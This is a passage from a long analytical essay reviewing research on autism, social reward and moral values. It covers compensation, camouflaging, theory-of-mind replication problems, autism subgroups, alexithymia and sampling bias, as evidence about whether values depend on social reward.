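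If Westra and Andrews are right, the effect of weaker social reward should vary from norm to norm. It might be negligible for a norm that parents state outright, and much larger for one that people learn from raised eyebrows. If several motives support a norm, weakening one could leave behaviour unchanged. Almost any pattern of results would therefore fit the account, which makes it hard to test with autistic people. Westra and Andrews accept that their view makes few general predictions.

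They also define norms by behaviour, as patterns of conformity that a community maintains through social incentives. They accept that this definition covers swarms of Mormon crickets, in which each cricket keeps marching partly because the one behind will eat it if it stops. Two groups can therefore follow the same norm without having the same values, and crickets can follow one without having anything we would call values.

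### Byrnes's doubts about learned drives

Byrnes doubts that culture can create a motive without help from an innate drive. He thinks people imitate others when they want to, either because someone has shown them how to get something they already wanted or because they admire the person. A 13-year-old copies the tastes of 17-year-olds and ignores those of 40-year-olds, though both groups are part of the surrounding culture. In Byrnes's view, culture influences what a person's friends and idols approve of, but an innate drive makes the person care about their approval.

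Byrnes also holds that a person keeps wanting to do something only if it continues to bring innate reward within a second or so, or if the person consciously sees it as a means to something else. Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who learns to stand up when an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for attention and smiles, but after enough repetition the feeling of standing up becomes rewarding in itself. Byrnes would expect this enjoyment to fade unless some innate reward continued. His rule is a conjecture about how learning works in the brain, and a habit might well outlast its reward by many years.

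If Byrnes is right, weaker approval reward should matter most when doing the right thing is hard. Suppose approval for owning up is worth 6 to most children but 3 to one child, and nothing else motivates them to own up. If embarrassment counts for 2 against owning up, they will all do it, but if it counts for 4, this child will stay quiet. A culture that punishes lying makes silence riskier, so it can hide the difference in most everyday situations. A child with no approval reward would own up only from fear of punishment or for some other reason, such as sympathy.

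Hu and colleagues' experiment with tainted money partly tests this. We would not expect weak approval reward alone to make autistic participants refuse the money more often than others in private. Byrnes could, however, attribute the refusals to sympathy for the animals.

### How much a match should change our minds

Values are robust here if children with weaker social rewards would reach much the same values as other children even without culture to make up the difference, and dependent if they would not. Suppose the two groups' values would match with probability 0.9 if values are robust, and with probability 0.2 if they are dependent and culture does not make up the difference. If culture makes up the difference completely with probability *c*, the probability of a match under dependence is *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*). The table shows how far a match should move someone who began with even odds.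 All the numbers are invented.

| Probability that culture fills in (*c*) | Probability of a match if values are dependent | Likelihood ratio | Probability that values are robust, after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |

In the last row, the match provides almost no evidence because it was likely under either hypothesis. More studies of the same kind would not help much, because the same culture could have produced all their matches, so the matches would not be independent. If ten matches were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 3.2, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 76%.

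A difference in values would be more informative. With *c* at 0.75, the probability of a difference is 0.1 if values are robust and 0.2 if they are dependent, so observing one should raise the probability of dependence from 50% to 67%. But this calculation assumes that culture can only make people more alike, when it can also make them differ. *Heritability* quotes an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society in which families neglect red-haired children and schools discriminate against them. Genes for red hair would correlate with low IQ scores there, even though they don't affect the brain. Excluding autistic children could affect their values in the same way.

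Researchers can compare places where culture puts more or less pressure on people, though they cannot remove culture entirely. "Tight" cultures, such as Japan's and India's, have many strict norms and little tolerance for people who break them, while "loose" cultures, such as the Netherlands', are more relaxed. If culture makes up for weak rewards, autistic and non-autistic people should differ less in tight cultures, at least on the norms those cultures enforce.

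Researchers could also compare norms within one culture. Adults tell nearly every child not to steal, but seldom explain how long to hold someone's gaze. If reward affects how people learn norms, and shared culture usually makes up for differences in reward, then autistic and non-autistic people should differ more on norms that nobody spells out. But unspoken norms are also harder to notice, so a larger difference could come from perception rather than reward. Even with a clear trend, drawing conclusions about a mind with no human culture would require assuming that the trend continues well beyond any human society.

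### Autistic communities and their norms

Many autistic people also share a culture with each other, in online forums and in groups that grew up alongside self-advocacy. This complicates Byrnes's rule of thumb that differences between people within a culture tend to come from innate drives and differences between cultures from learning. Two adults on the same street may not share a culture, because, as Westra and Andrews point out, the people whose opinions matter to someone need not live nearby. Immigrants may keep following the norms of the country they left, and one person can belong to several communities with conflicting norms. An autistic adult who spends every evening on a forum may get more norms from it than from the neighbours.

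Researchers who recruit autistic participants from a single online forum could mistake the forum's culture for an effect of autism. If its members admire bluntness and distrust officials, even participants who grew up in a dozen different countries may share these values because they have been reading the same posts. People who were already blunt may also have been more likely to join, and members may play up the shared values to show that they belong.

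The online surveys found lower ratings of loyalty and authority among autistic adults, but Dempsey and colleagues did not find them among autistic children. Community norms could explain the difference, since children are less likely to have joined an autistic community. The contrast is weak evidence, though, because the study of children was so small.

An innate difference could also give rise to a community's norms. People who find small talk exhausting may form a group that does without it, and the group may then turn a mild preference into a principle. A survey of its members would overstate how much of that value was innate.

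To separate these explanations, researchers could follow people diagnosed as adults, starting before they join an autistic community, along with non-autistic partners and relatives who spend time in the same groups. If members' values change after joining, or if the non-autistic members adopt the group's values, culture is probably responsible. A difference that appears in young children in several countries, before they have met many other autistic people, would be much better evidence of an innate cause.

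## Allowing for compensatory learning

Shared culture can teach people who find different things rewarding to behave alike. People can also work out for themselves how to fit in, as Grandin did with a library of mental videotapes. If such compensatory learning is common among autistic people, they may behave like non-autistic people even though they think differently and perhaps care about different things.

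Suppose a woman comes back to her office from a meeting at which her manager cancelled her project. Two colleagues ask how it went, and she says "fine". Both offer to take her out for coffee. The first hears how flat her voice is, feels a little of her disappointment, and makes the offer almost without thinking. The second doesn't pick up the tone and reasons it out:

1. She usually talks at length after a meeting, and today she said one word.
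2. She had worked on the project for a year, and people are normally upset to lose something like that.
3. People at work often say "fine" when they are not.
4. So she is probably upset, and people in her position have welcomed an offer of coffee before.

An onlooker would see both colleagues show the same kindness, a few seconds apart. But the two routes give different results in harder cases. At the end of a long day in a noisy office, the second colleague may not get through all the steps. If the woman they are being kind to is secretly relieved that the project is over, the first colleague may hear it in her voice, while the second colleague's rules give the wrong answer.

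Neither route determines why the person wants to help. The second colleague may make this effort because he cares that she is unhappy, while the first may feel some sympathy but make the offer mainly to be liked. Most research on compensation in autism is about how people work out what others think and feel, not about what they themselves value.

### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel "theory of mind". In the best-known test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room, and then watches Ann move it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there.

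Most children pass such tests from about age four. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes an early experiment in which 80% of the autistic children failed, although their verbal mental age (the age at which an average child has the same command of language) was above five. Citing a review by the psychologist Francesca Happé, it reports that most autistic children pass once their verbal mental age is at least 11.

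One explanation for the long delay is that these children eventually solve the test in words, as a logic puzzle. But *Assessing False-Belief Understanding in Children with Autism Using a Computer Application* notes that false-belief scores are related to language ability in typically developing children too, and that deaf children with hearing parents also pass late. The test may not even be specific to understanding minds. In an experiment described in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, a signpost pointed to a box, and the experimenter then swapped the boxes so that the sign was wrong. Autistic children with verbal ages of 4 to 10 tended to fail this test, which doesn't involve beliefs, as well as the false-belief test.

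Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009), in *Mindblind eyes*, looked for more direct evidence of a different route. They tested 19 adults with Asperger's and 17 non-autistic adults, with an average IQ of about 115 in each group. Everyone with Asperger's passed the standard false-belief tests. The participants then watched films without any speech while a device tracked their eyes:

1. A puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes. A light and a chime come on, and an actor reaches through the window above that box to get the ball. This teaches the viewer what to expect.
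2. In the critical film, the actor looks away while the puppet moves the ball to the other box and then takes it away altogether.
3. The light and chime come on again. A viewer who is keeping track of the actor's belief should look at the window above the box where she last saw the ball.

The score was the time looking at the correct window minus the time looking at the other, divided by the total. It averaged 0.42 in the non-autistic group and almost exactly zero in the Asperger's group. Senju and colleagues concluded that the adults with Asperger's did not track beliefs spontaneously, and suggested that they passed the spoken tests through compensatory learning.

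The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Thirteen of the 17 non-autistic adults looked at the correct window first, compared with 8 of the 19 with Asperger's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The accepted manuscript gives *p* = .003 for the difference in looking scores, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a *p* of about .03.

Other researchers have had trouble getting the expected result even from people who are not autistic. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tested 78 two-year-olds, but only 17 met the original criteria for inclusion, and 6 of those looked at the correct window first. They also tested 115 adults and had to exclude 61. Of the remaining 54, 36 looked at the correct window first, which is better than chance. Two of the researchers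 behind the original toddler experiment then took part in a further attempt. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that its 160 toddlers anticipated what the actor would do. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* (Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy, 2019) describes the wider record as a puzzling mixture of successes, partial successes and failures.

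The idea still has some support, at least for adults. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a collaboration between many laboratories, found that the eye movements of 703 adults differed according to whether an actor knew something, though this is a simpler distinction than a false belief. Wu, Lim and colleagues redesigned the task with more trials and better controls in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* (2024). Autistic adults again did as well as others on an explicit test but not on the eye-movement test.

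Still, the original study was too small for such a noisy measure. If two thirds of non-autistic adults look at the correct window first, as in Schuwerk and colleagues' sample, and autistic adults look at either window first at random, a study would need about 135 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Shallow and deep compensation

In *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, Livingston and Happé (2017) define compensation as whatever improves a person's outward behaviour while the underlying difficulty persists. Their model is dyslexia, where the underlying difficulty is with the sounds of words and researchers can measure it fairly well. Some dyslexic children become good readers, but as adults they still do poorly on sensitive tests such as naming pictures rapidly, and they read more slowly than others when timed. They seem to rely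 on visual memory and context.

Livingston and Happé likewise argue that an autistic person with good social skills may not have a milder form of autism. Someone with a large difficulty who compensates a lot can behave just like someone with a small difficulty. Livingston and Happé distinguish shallow compensation, which they compare to a blind person's white stick, from deep compensation, which is more like echolocation. The stick helps someone avoid obstacles, while echolocation uses sound to give a rich picture of the surroundings, as sight does. Laughing when others laugh is shallow compensation, while working out from remembered details why the joke was funny would be deep. The table summarises what they expect in these two cases and in two others where the difficulty itself has eased.

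| Why social behaviour improved | Everyday situations | Theory-of-mind tests | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow compensation | Good only when structured and predictable | Fails sensitive tests, may reason through explicit ones | Effortful, breaks down under stress |
| Deep compensation | Good | Passes, perhaps slowly | Unusual brain activity during the tests |
| The difficulty has gone | Good | Passes | No more effort than for anyone else |
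| The ability matured late | May struggle when several cues must be combined | Passes, but less quickly | Skills appear in the usual order, with a delay |

Researchers have tested only some of these predictions. In *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018) studied 136 adolescents aged 10 to 15, of whom 101 met the criteria for autism and 35 had a milder set of autistic traits. The participants described four animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels, and trained examiners rated their social behaviour in a one-to-one assessment. Of the 82 who scored poorly on the animations, 42 still had good social ratings. The researchers called these 42 the high compensators and compared them with the other 40.

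The high compensators had a higher average IQ (95 against 86) and did better on tests of executive function, which covers planning, switching between tasks and suppressing impulses (*d* = 0.65). They also reported more anxiety (*d* = 0.53, just short of statistical significance), and their parents mostly did not notice it. The two groups did not differ reliably in repetitive behaviour or attention to detail, so the high compensators did not seem less autistic in general.

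This is what we would expect if some young people use intelligence and self-control to make up for weak intuition, but the method exaggerates how many do. A score counted as poor if it was no better than the median of 75 typically developing adolescents, so about half of those adolescents would have had "poor" theory of mind too. The test used only four animations, so some participants must also have scored low by bad luck, and they would look like compensators without compensating for anything. The high compensators also scored slightly better than the other group (2.7 against 2.2 out of 8), though the difference was not significant. Livingston and colleagues suggest that some of the participants' non-autistic twins may be compensating too, because 29 of 67 (43%) scored at or below the median, but that is no more than one would expect of any group of teenagers.

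### Camouflaging

Camouflaging means hiding autistic traits around other people. It overlaps with compensation, and researchers define the two differently. Hull and colleagues, who asked autistic adults about camouflaging for a 2017 study, treated compensation and masking as separate parts of it. Livingston and Happé count both as compensation. Livingston and colleagues later distinguished masking from compensation with the example of someone who cannot tell jokes from lies. That person could mask the problem by laughing along with everyone else, or compensate by learning a rule, such as that someone who says something untrue while laughing is probably joking.

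The distinction between masking and compensation matters for values because masking can be entirely performance. Faking an interest in football to get through lunch doesn't make someone value football, but working out a rule for recognising when a friend is upset can help them be a better friend.

In Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019), *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, 136 adults described their compensatory strategies online. Fifty-eight had an autism diagnosis, 19 considered themselves autistic without one, and 59 had social difficulties but were not autistic as far as they knew. They planned small talk, copied phrases from television, and combined gesture, expression and context to infer what somebody was feeling. A few of the more complex strategies became second nature, but many failed in groups or when a conversation took an unexpected turn. One man compared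 compensating to speaking a foreign language well, though "it's never native".

Of the diagnosed participants who rated their strategies, 56% found them tiring, compared with 29% of those who did not consider themselves autistic. Many connected the effort with anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts. Some said that doctors and employers had refused to believe they needed help because they seemed too normal. But participants also credited compensation with getting them jobs and friends, and 50% of the diagnosed group would recommend their strategies to others.

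These studies cannot show how much of the distress comes from compensation. Anxious people may have more reason to hide their difficulties, and bullying could cause both the anxiety and the hiding. Earlier work by Lai and colleagues also found only a correlation, between camouflaging and depression in autistic men. They measured camouflaging as the gap between outward behaviour and both test scores and self-reported traits, but Livingston and Happé point out that a person may report more traits because they are more aware of them.

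### Why autism is not a human minus social reward

The arguments from autism to AI tend to treat an autistic adult as an ordinary human without social reward. In *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) criticised psychologists for often explaining developmental conditions in a similar way, as the normal adult mind with one component missing. Such explanations assume that the rest of the mind develops as it would have done anyway, which they called Residual Normality. But a difference present from birth affects what the child learns, so the other parts of the mind may develop differently too, whereas a stroke in adulthood can remove an ability from a mind that has finished developing.

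The main human example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people have difficulty with spatial tasks but score in the normal range on standard tests of recognising faces. Researchers had concluded from these scores that face recognition was unaffected. Closer study found that people with Williams syndrome achieved normal scores through an unusual process. They did better with faces that had a single distinctive feature than with faces they had to recognise from the arrangement of features, while other participants showed no such difference.

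Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also trained small neural networks to form the past tense of English verbs, and damaged them either before or after training. Removing just 2.5% of the connections from a trained network reduced its accuracy on regular verbs to about 90%. They had to remove 80% before training to do the same harm, because the network learned to compensate with the remaining connections. By contrast, a trained network could tolerate a lot of random noise, but a much smaller amount throughout training prevented the network from learning anything.

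In a second simulation, the network had two routes from verb to past tense, one better suited to regular verbs and the other to exceptions. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged one route before training, the other took over part of its work, and performance was somewhat worse on every kind of verb. Residual Normality was false for this network. They acknowledge that it can hold elsewhere. If one route carries only information about where an object is and another only about what it is, neither can take over the other's work.

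Critics replied in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) that no developmental disorder had been shown to produce a fundamentally different mental structure, and that the evidence supported Residual Normality. The networks prove nothing about autism, but anyone who subtracts one part and assumes the rest is unchanged has to justify that assumption, which seems especially doubtful for social reward. A child who finds faces less interesting from the first year will spend that time on something else, have different conversations and get different reactions from adults. Twenty years later, that person will differ from other adults in experience and habits of thought as well as in social reward.

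Compensatory learning is a problem for both arguments about values. If autistic adults care less about group loyalty, the cause could be a habit of reasoning from explicit rules that developed in response to the original difference. If they care as much as other people about honesty, another drive may have taken over, such as the love of order that McGeer suggested. We also can't infer the size of the original difference from the final result, since a network can recover from losing most of its connections yet fail because of a little noise.

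The comparison with networks also leaves out motivation. The damaged network learned another way to form the past tense because the training program kept correcting its mistakes against the same target. Like the network's method, theory of mind is a means to a goal. A child who can't read a friend's face may find another way to learn what the friend feels, provided the child wants to know. Social reward helps determine what the child wants. If it were missing altogether, something else would have to motivate the child to compensate, and evidence that people can make up for a missing ability does not show that they can make up for the loss of this motive.

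### Learned principles and the wish to connect

Someone can learn to give the approved answer on a moral questionnaire, or to offer coffee at the right moment, without caring much about the other person. Behaving like other people is therefore weak evidence of sharing their values, and the same caution applies to AI models that behave well. This evidence is weakest in public, where people have the most reason to camouflage, so private choices are better evidence. In Hu and colleagues' study, autistic participants refused money that would also have benefited a bad cause, and they did so at least as firmly when nobody was watching, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look normal.

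People who do not manage their reputations automatically may still do so deliberately when it matters to them. This could reconcile camouflaging with the finding that autistic adults give no more to charity when somebody is watching. Many participants in the 2019 study weighed the costs of camouflaging against the benefits, and made an effort when it might lead to a friendship but not with strangers they would never see again. Cage and colleagues' participants likewise gave more to an observer who could return the favour.

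Values learned through explicit reasoning can be genuine. Many non-autistic people come to oppose factory farming because of an argument in a book, and feel nothing in particular when they see a packet of chicken. If they stop buying it and still refuse it when they eat alone, we accept that they care. An explicit principle may even be steadier than a feeling, which depends on who is in view, though it can also be too rigid.

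Fatigue might help to distinguish principles from performance. Livingston and Happé predict that shallow compensation fails when people are tired or have to do two things at once. Researchers could test this by giving autistic and non-autistic participants a demanding second task. If the autistic participants made less eye contact and small talk but remained as honest as before, their honesty was probably not part of the performance. If honesty declined more in the autistic group, that would suggest they had been making an effort to be honest, though people can make that effort because they value honesty.

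The effort people put into compensating is evidence of how much reward they expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evening with friends takes one person 1 unit of effort and another person 5. If both choose to go, the second must expect to gain at least 5 from it, while the first might expect only a little over 1. The gain may be something other than company, since people also compensate to keep a job or to avoid being bullied. But of the 58 diagnosed adults in the 2019 study, 50 described some social motivation, such as wanting friends or not wanting to hurt anyone's feelings. A person can want company and still find it exhausting, as intense world theory would also predict.

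For people like these, the first premise of the robustness and dependence arguments may be false. They have difficulty reading others, but they may find the prospect of company as rewarding as anyone does. If so, their values reveal little about what happens when social reward is weak. People who do not much want company would reveal more, but they have less reason to compensate and would be less likely to answer an advertisement asking people how they compensate.

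## Allowing for differences among autistic people and for who is studied

Some autistic people long for company and others are content without it, so there may be no single "autistic reward function". Suppose that three in ten autistic people find company much less rewarding than most people do, and the other seven find it as rewarding as anyone does. On average, autistic people would then find company less rewarding. If the three had unusual values and the seven had ordinary ones, a survey that mostly reached the seven would find that autistic people have ordinary values. Someone who combined these results would conclude that values do not depend on reward, although in this example they depend on it completely.

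### Classes of autism and their genetics

Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, looked for groups within autism using parents' reports on 5,392 autistic children in the United States, aged 4 to 18. The reports covered 239 features, such as repetitive movements, anxiety and the age at which the child first walked. Litman and colleagues fitted a mixture model, which assumes that the children come from several hidden classes. If π₁ is the share of children in class 1 and *f*₁(*x*) is the probability that a child in that class has the features *x*, the probability of seeing those features in any child is

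π₁*f*₁(*x*) + π₂*f*₂(*x*) + π₃*f*₃(*x*) + …

The program adjusts the shares and probabilities until the actual reports are as likely as possible. A child's probability of belonging to class 1 is then the first term divided by the sum. Litman and colleagues chose four classes.

| Class | Share of children | What parents reported, compared with other autistic children | Genetic findings |
|---|---|---|---|
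| Social/behavioral | 37% | More social difficulties, repetitive behaviour, attention problems and anxiety, but no developmental delay | Common variants linked to ADHD and depression, and rare mutations in genes most active after birth |
| Moderate challenges | 34% | Fewer difficulties in every area | Rare mutations in genes that tolerate damage somewhat better |
| Mixed, with developmental delay | 19% | Late milestones, but less ADHD, anxiety and depression | Rare damaging variants, both new and inherited, often in genes most active before birth |
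| Broadly affected | 10% | More difficulties in every area | The most new damaging mutations |

Very similar classes appeared in a separate group of 861 children whom clinicians had assessed. Mutations in different classes also tended to affect different biological processes, with little overlap. This makes it plausible that autism arises through several biological routes, which need not all affect reward in the same way.

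The study cannot show whether they do, because none of the questionnaires measured responses to reward. The classes may also have no sharp boundaries, since a mixture model can divide people into classes even if they vary smoothly. No single statistical test identified four as the right number of classes, and Litman and colleagues chose it partly because clinicians found those four the easiest to interpret.

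Autistic people can also be grouped by age at diagnosis. *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis* (Zhang, Grove and colleagues, 2025) compares two explanations for late diagnosis. People diagnosed late might have the same genetic causes as those diagnosed early, but in a weaker form that takes longer to notice, or they might have partly different causes. The data came from 18,965 autistic people in Denmark and 28,165 in the United States. Common genetic variants accounted for about 11% of the variation in age at diagnosis. The variants associated with autism fell into two sets, one linked to earlier diagnosis and the other to later diagnosis. The genetic correlation between the sets was only 0.38, on a scale where 1 means the same influences and 0 means unrelated ones. The set linked to later diagnosis overlapped much more with the genetics of ADHD and depression.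 Zhang and colleagues conclude that the causes are partly different.

They also used data from three studies that had tracked children for years, each with between 89 and 188 autistic children. Some of these children had emotional and social difficulties from early childhood, which then stayed stable or eased slightly. Others had few difficulties at first and more in adolescence, and in two of the three studies these children tended to be diagnosed later. The social motivation hypothesis requires a difference in social reward that begins early in life, and the children whose difficulties appeared late may not have had one. But the questionnaire asked carers about problems, and they might not have seen one in a toddler who quietly ignored other children.

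### What an average can hide

To make the opening example more precise, suppose that 30% of autistic people respond to social reward 1.5 standard deviations more weakly than usual, and the other 70% do not differ from non-autistic people. The average difference is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 standard deviations. Mixing the two kinds of people also widens the spread of the autistic group, to √(1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.5²) = 1.21 times the usual. Dividing 0.45 by the pooled spread of the autistic and non-autistic groups, about 1.11, gives a *d* of 0.40. Baumeister and colleagues found values of 0.39 and 0.44 for wanting, so their result could come from a large difference in a minority of autistic people or a small difference in all of them.

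| | Every autistic person shifted by 0.40 | 30% shifted by 1.5, the rest not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size *d* | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Spread, compared with non-autistic people | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Autistic people below the non-autistic average | 66% | 63% |
| Autistic people more than two standard deviations below it | 5% | 11% |

The best clues are the spread of responses and the number of people with very weak ones. Baumeister and colleagues report almost identical spreads during anticipation, 1.53 in both groups on the left side of the brain and 1.58 against 1.59 on the right. With groups of 212 and 181 people, chance would usually change the ratio of the two spreads by about 7%, so a true ratio of 1.21 would rarely come out as 1.00. If the reported figures are the raw spreads, this counts against so stark a mixture.

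The figures may come from a statistical model that assumes equal spreads in both groups, in which case they would match whatever the raw data looked like. The spreads for the delivery of rewards match just as closely, and samples of this size would not usually agree so well in every comparison. Even with raw figures, a milder mixture would be hard to rule out. For example, if half of autistic people had a response 0.9 standard deviations weaker, *d* would be 0.43 and the ratio of the spreads only 1.10.

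Baumeister and colleagues also found that the two groups' scores were distributed differently. Their test uses the largest gap between the groups in the share of people scoring below any given level. The gap was 0.16 on the left and 0.19 on the right, but both columns of the table predict a gap of about 0.16, so the test can't distinguish the two columns.

In *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) recommend plotting everyone's scores and checking whether a mixture of curves fits them better than a single curve, after penalizing the mixture for its extra complexity. They also suggest measuring people twice and comparing the scores with an independent measure. Members of a real subgroup should respond weakly both times, and might also spend less of their free time with others. Such subgroups exist for some traits. For example,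 about 30% of autistic people have unusually high levels of serotonin in their blood.

An average can also hide a subgroup. If 30% of autistic people had much weaker social rewards and another 30% had social rewards that were stronger by the same amount, the two would cancel out and *d* would be zero, although the autistic group's spread would be 1.5 times the usual. Something like this would happen if the social motivation hypothesis were right about some autistic people and intense world theory about others. Researchers seldom remind readers of this possibility. Loth and colleagues found that over 95% of the abstracts in their search did not include the words "on average".

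The effect of reward on values would be much easier to study if researchers could identify the autistic people with weak social rewards. Suppose again that weakening social reward by one standard deviation reduces concern about harm by half a standard deviation. A comparison of all autistic people with non-autistic people would still need about 325 people in each group. The 30% of autistic people with weak rewards would differ from non-autistic people by 0.75 standard deviations, so a comparison using only this subgroup would need about 30 people in each group. But this subgroup is hard to identify. By Litman and colleagues' formula, an autistic person whose measured response is exactly 1.5 standard deviations below the usual has only a 57% chance of belonging to it, because some people in the much larger group with ordinary rewards also score that low.

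### ADHD and other conditions

Many autistic people also have ADHD, depression or anxiety, and Unruh and Mosconi note that differences in reward processing are common in all three. These conditions could therefore account for some of the difference between autistic and non-autistic groups. Baumeister and colleagues excluded anyone with a reported psychiatric disorder from their non-autistic group but not from their autistic group, which adds to this concern. Other researchers have found similarly weak anticipation of reward in people with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

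Baumeister and colleagues did examine ADHD. They had no confirmed diagnoses of it, so they used symptom questionnaires to divide most of the autistic participants into 118 without ADHD and 69 with it. They expected the participants with both conditions to differ most from the non-autistic group, but the difference was clearer in those without ADHD (*d* of 0.40 on the left and 0.46 on the right) than in those with it (0.30 and 0.32, not statistically significant). Baumeister and colleagues suggest that ADHD may partly counteract the effect of autism on wanting.

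This reads too much into the results. The two autistic subgroups differed by only about 0.1, which was far from significant, and the smaller subgroup was bound to give a less certain result. With groups this size, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 or more between them. The results do make it unlikely that ADHD explains the weak anticipation, since the difference was at least as large in autistic people without ADHD.

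Adjusting for ADHD is not always right. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the genetic influences on later-diagnosed autism overlap considerably with those on ADHD, so a researcher who adjusts for ADHD may remove part of what makes people with later diagnoses autistic. For the arguments about values, the diagnosis matters less than when the difference in reward began. Someone who first becomes depressed at 30 may lose interest in company, but they have already learned to value honesty. We can therefore learn little from their case about whether a child with weak social rewards would have learned to value it.

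### Alexithymia and sympathy

Alexithymia could distort the evidence on sympathy in particular. About half of autistic people have it, but rarely more than 5% of people in community samples do, according to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026). If alexithymia lowered a person's emotional response to others' suffering by one standard deviation and autism itself had no effect, the autistic group's average would still be 0.45 standard deviations lower because more of its members have alexithymia.

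In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia* (2010), Bird, Silani and colleagues measured how strongly the left anterior insula, a brain region involved in feeling emotion, responded to other people's pain. People with more alexithymia had weaker responses, whether or not they were autistic. Once Bird and colleagues took alexithymia into account, the autistic and non-autistic groups did not differ.

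*Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* (2023) describes mixed results from later studies. Mul and colleagues found that alexithymia contributed to the difference between autistic and non-autistic people in sharing others' feelings, but not in working out what others feel. Shah and colleagues found that an autism diagnosis predicted both kinds of empathy better than alexithymia did. The evidence supports alexithymia as one cause of differences in empathy, but does not rule out a separate effect of autism.

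*Common and Distinct Impacts of Autistic Traits and Alexithymia on Social Reward* (Foulkes, Bird and colleagues, 2015) applied the same idea to social reward. The researchers asked 472 American adults from the general population how much they enjoyed six kinds of social experience, and measured their autistic traits and alexithymia. Each number in the table is the change in enjoyment, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait, adjusted for age and gender.

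| What people enjoy | Autistic traits, ignoring alexithymia | Autistic traits, allowing for alexithymia | Alexithymia, allowing for autistic traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising in groups | −0.58 | −0.59 | 0.03 |
| Being admired | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Kind, reciprocal relationships | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.35 |
| Sexual relationships | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Being cruel to others or using them | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
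| Letting others take control | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

Enjoying admiration is close to Byrnes's approval reward, and enjoying kind relationships is somewhat closer to his sympathy reward. On this reading, people with many autistic traits have a weaker approval reward whether or not they have alexithymia, but much of the apparent weakness in their sympathy reward is associated with alexithymia. The apparent link between autistic traits and enjoying cruelty disappears once alexithymia is accounted for.

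If the same were true of autistic people, those without alexithymia would have a weaker approval reward and a nearly ordinary sympathy reward, which is roughly what must be true for the dependence argument to explain the surveys of values. Those with alexithymia would have weaker rewards of both kinds, and we would expect them to care less about harm. A study could test this by comparing the values of the two groups.

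The figures need some caution because Foulkes and colleagues did not recruit people for having an autism diagnosis. The questionnaire they used to measure autistic traits also includes questions about enjoying social occasions, which must inflate the figure for socialising. People with alexithymia, who have trouble noticing their own feelings, may fail to notice that they enjoy something. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because alexithymia made almost no difference to how much people said they enjoyed groups.

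Similar scores for autistic traits can also have different sources. Pieslinger, Wiskerke and Igelström (2022), in *Contributions of face processing, social anhedonia and mentalizing*, studied 148 adults, about 5% of them autistic. People who took less pleasure in company had more social autistic traits, and so did people who had trouble recognising faces, as roughly a third of autistic people do. Someone who avoids parties because they can't tell the guests apart may find friendship as rewarding as anyone else.

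### Who takes part

Most research on autism leaves out a large part of the autistic population. *Selection bias on intellectual ability in autism research* (Russell, Mandy and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 301 studies from four leading autism journals in 2016. It excluded any study whose title limited it to a subgroup, such as "high-functioning" people. Among the studies that reported intellectual ability, an estimated 94% of autistic participants had no intellectual disability (97% in psychology studies). Russell and colleagues estimate that only about half of all autistic people have no intellectual disability, though the figure from US monitoring is nearer 60%. In the 50 studies that reported how many participants had little or no speech, only about 2% did.

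Deliberate exclusion explains only part of the gap. When Russell and colleagues set aside the studies that had deliberately excluded people with intellectual disabilities, 89% of the remaining participants still had no intellectual disability. Researchers also tend to overlook the omission when they cite such work. Of 187 later papers citing studies that had no participants with an intellectual disability, 91% treated the findings as true of autism in general.

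Samples also depend on who volunteers. In the mixture example, suppose that the 30% with weak social rewards volunteered for research a third as often as other autistic people, perhaps because they disliked meeting strangers. They would make up one in eight of the participants, and *d* would fall from 0.40 to 0.18. Online surveys don't require people to meet anyone, but they attract a different group. In *Empathy and Autism* (2024), an online study, autistic people reported sharing others' feelings less than non-autistic people did, contrary to an earlier in-person study. The researchers suggest that the online participants may have differed from the earlier ones in education, employment and intellectual ability.

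The people who receive a diagnosis have changed as well. In *Temporal Changes in Effect Sizes*, Rødgaard, Jensen and colleagues (2019) used data on 27,723 people from 11 meta-analyses to see whether differences between autistic and non-autistic groups had changed. The differences became smaller over time on all seven measures, and the trend was statistically significant on five. On those five, the average difference fell by 45% to more than 80% between 2000 and 2015. In theory of mind, *d* fell by about 0.045 a year. Differences between people with and without schizophrenia showed no such trend, and changes in study quality did not explain the trend in autism. Rødgaard and colleagues think the likely cause is that clinicians now diagnose autism in people who differ less from everyone else.

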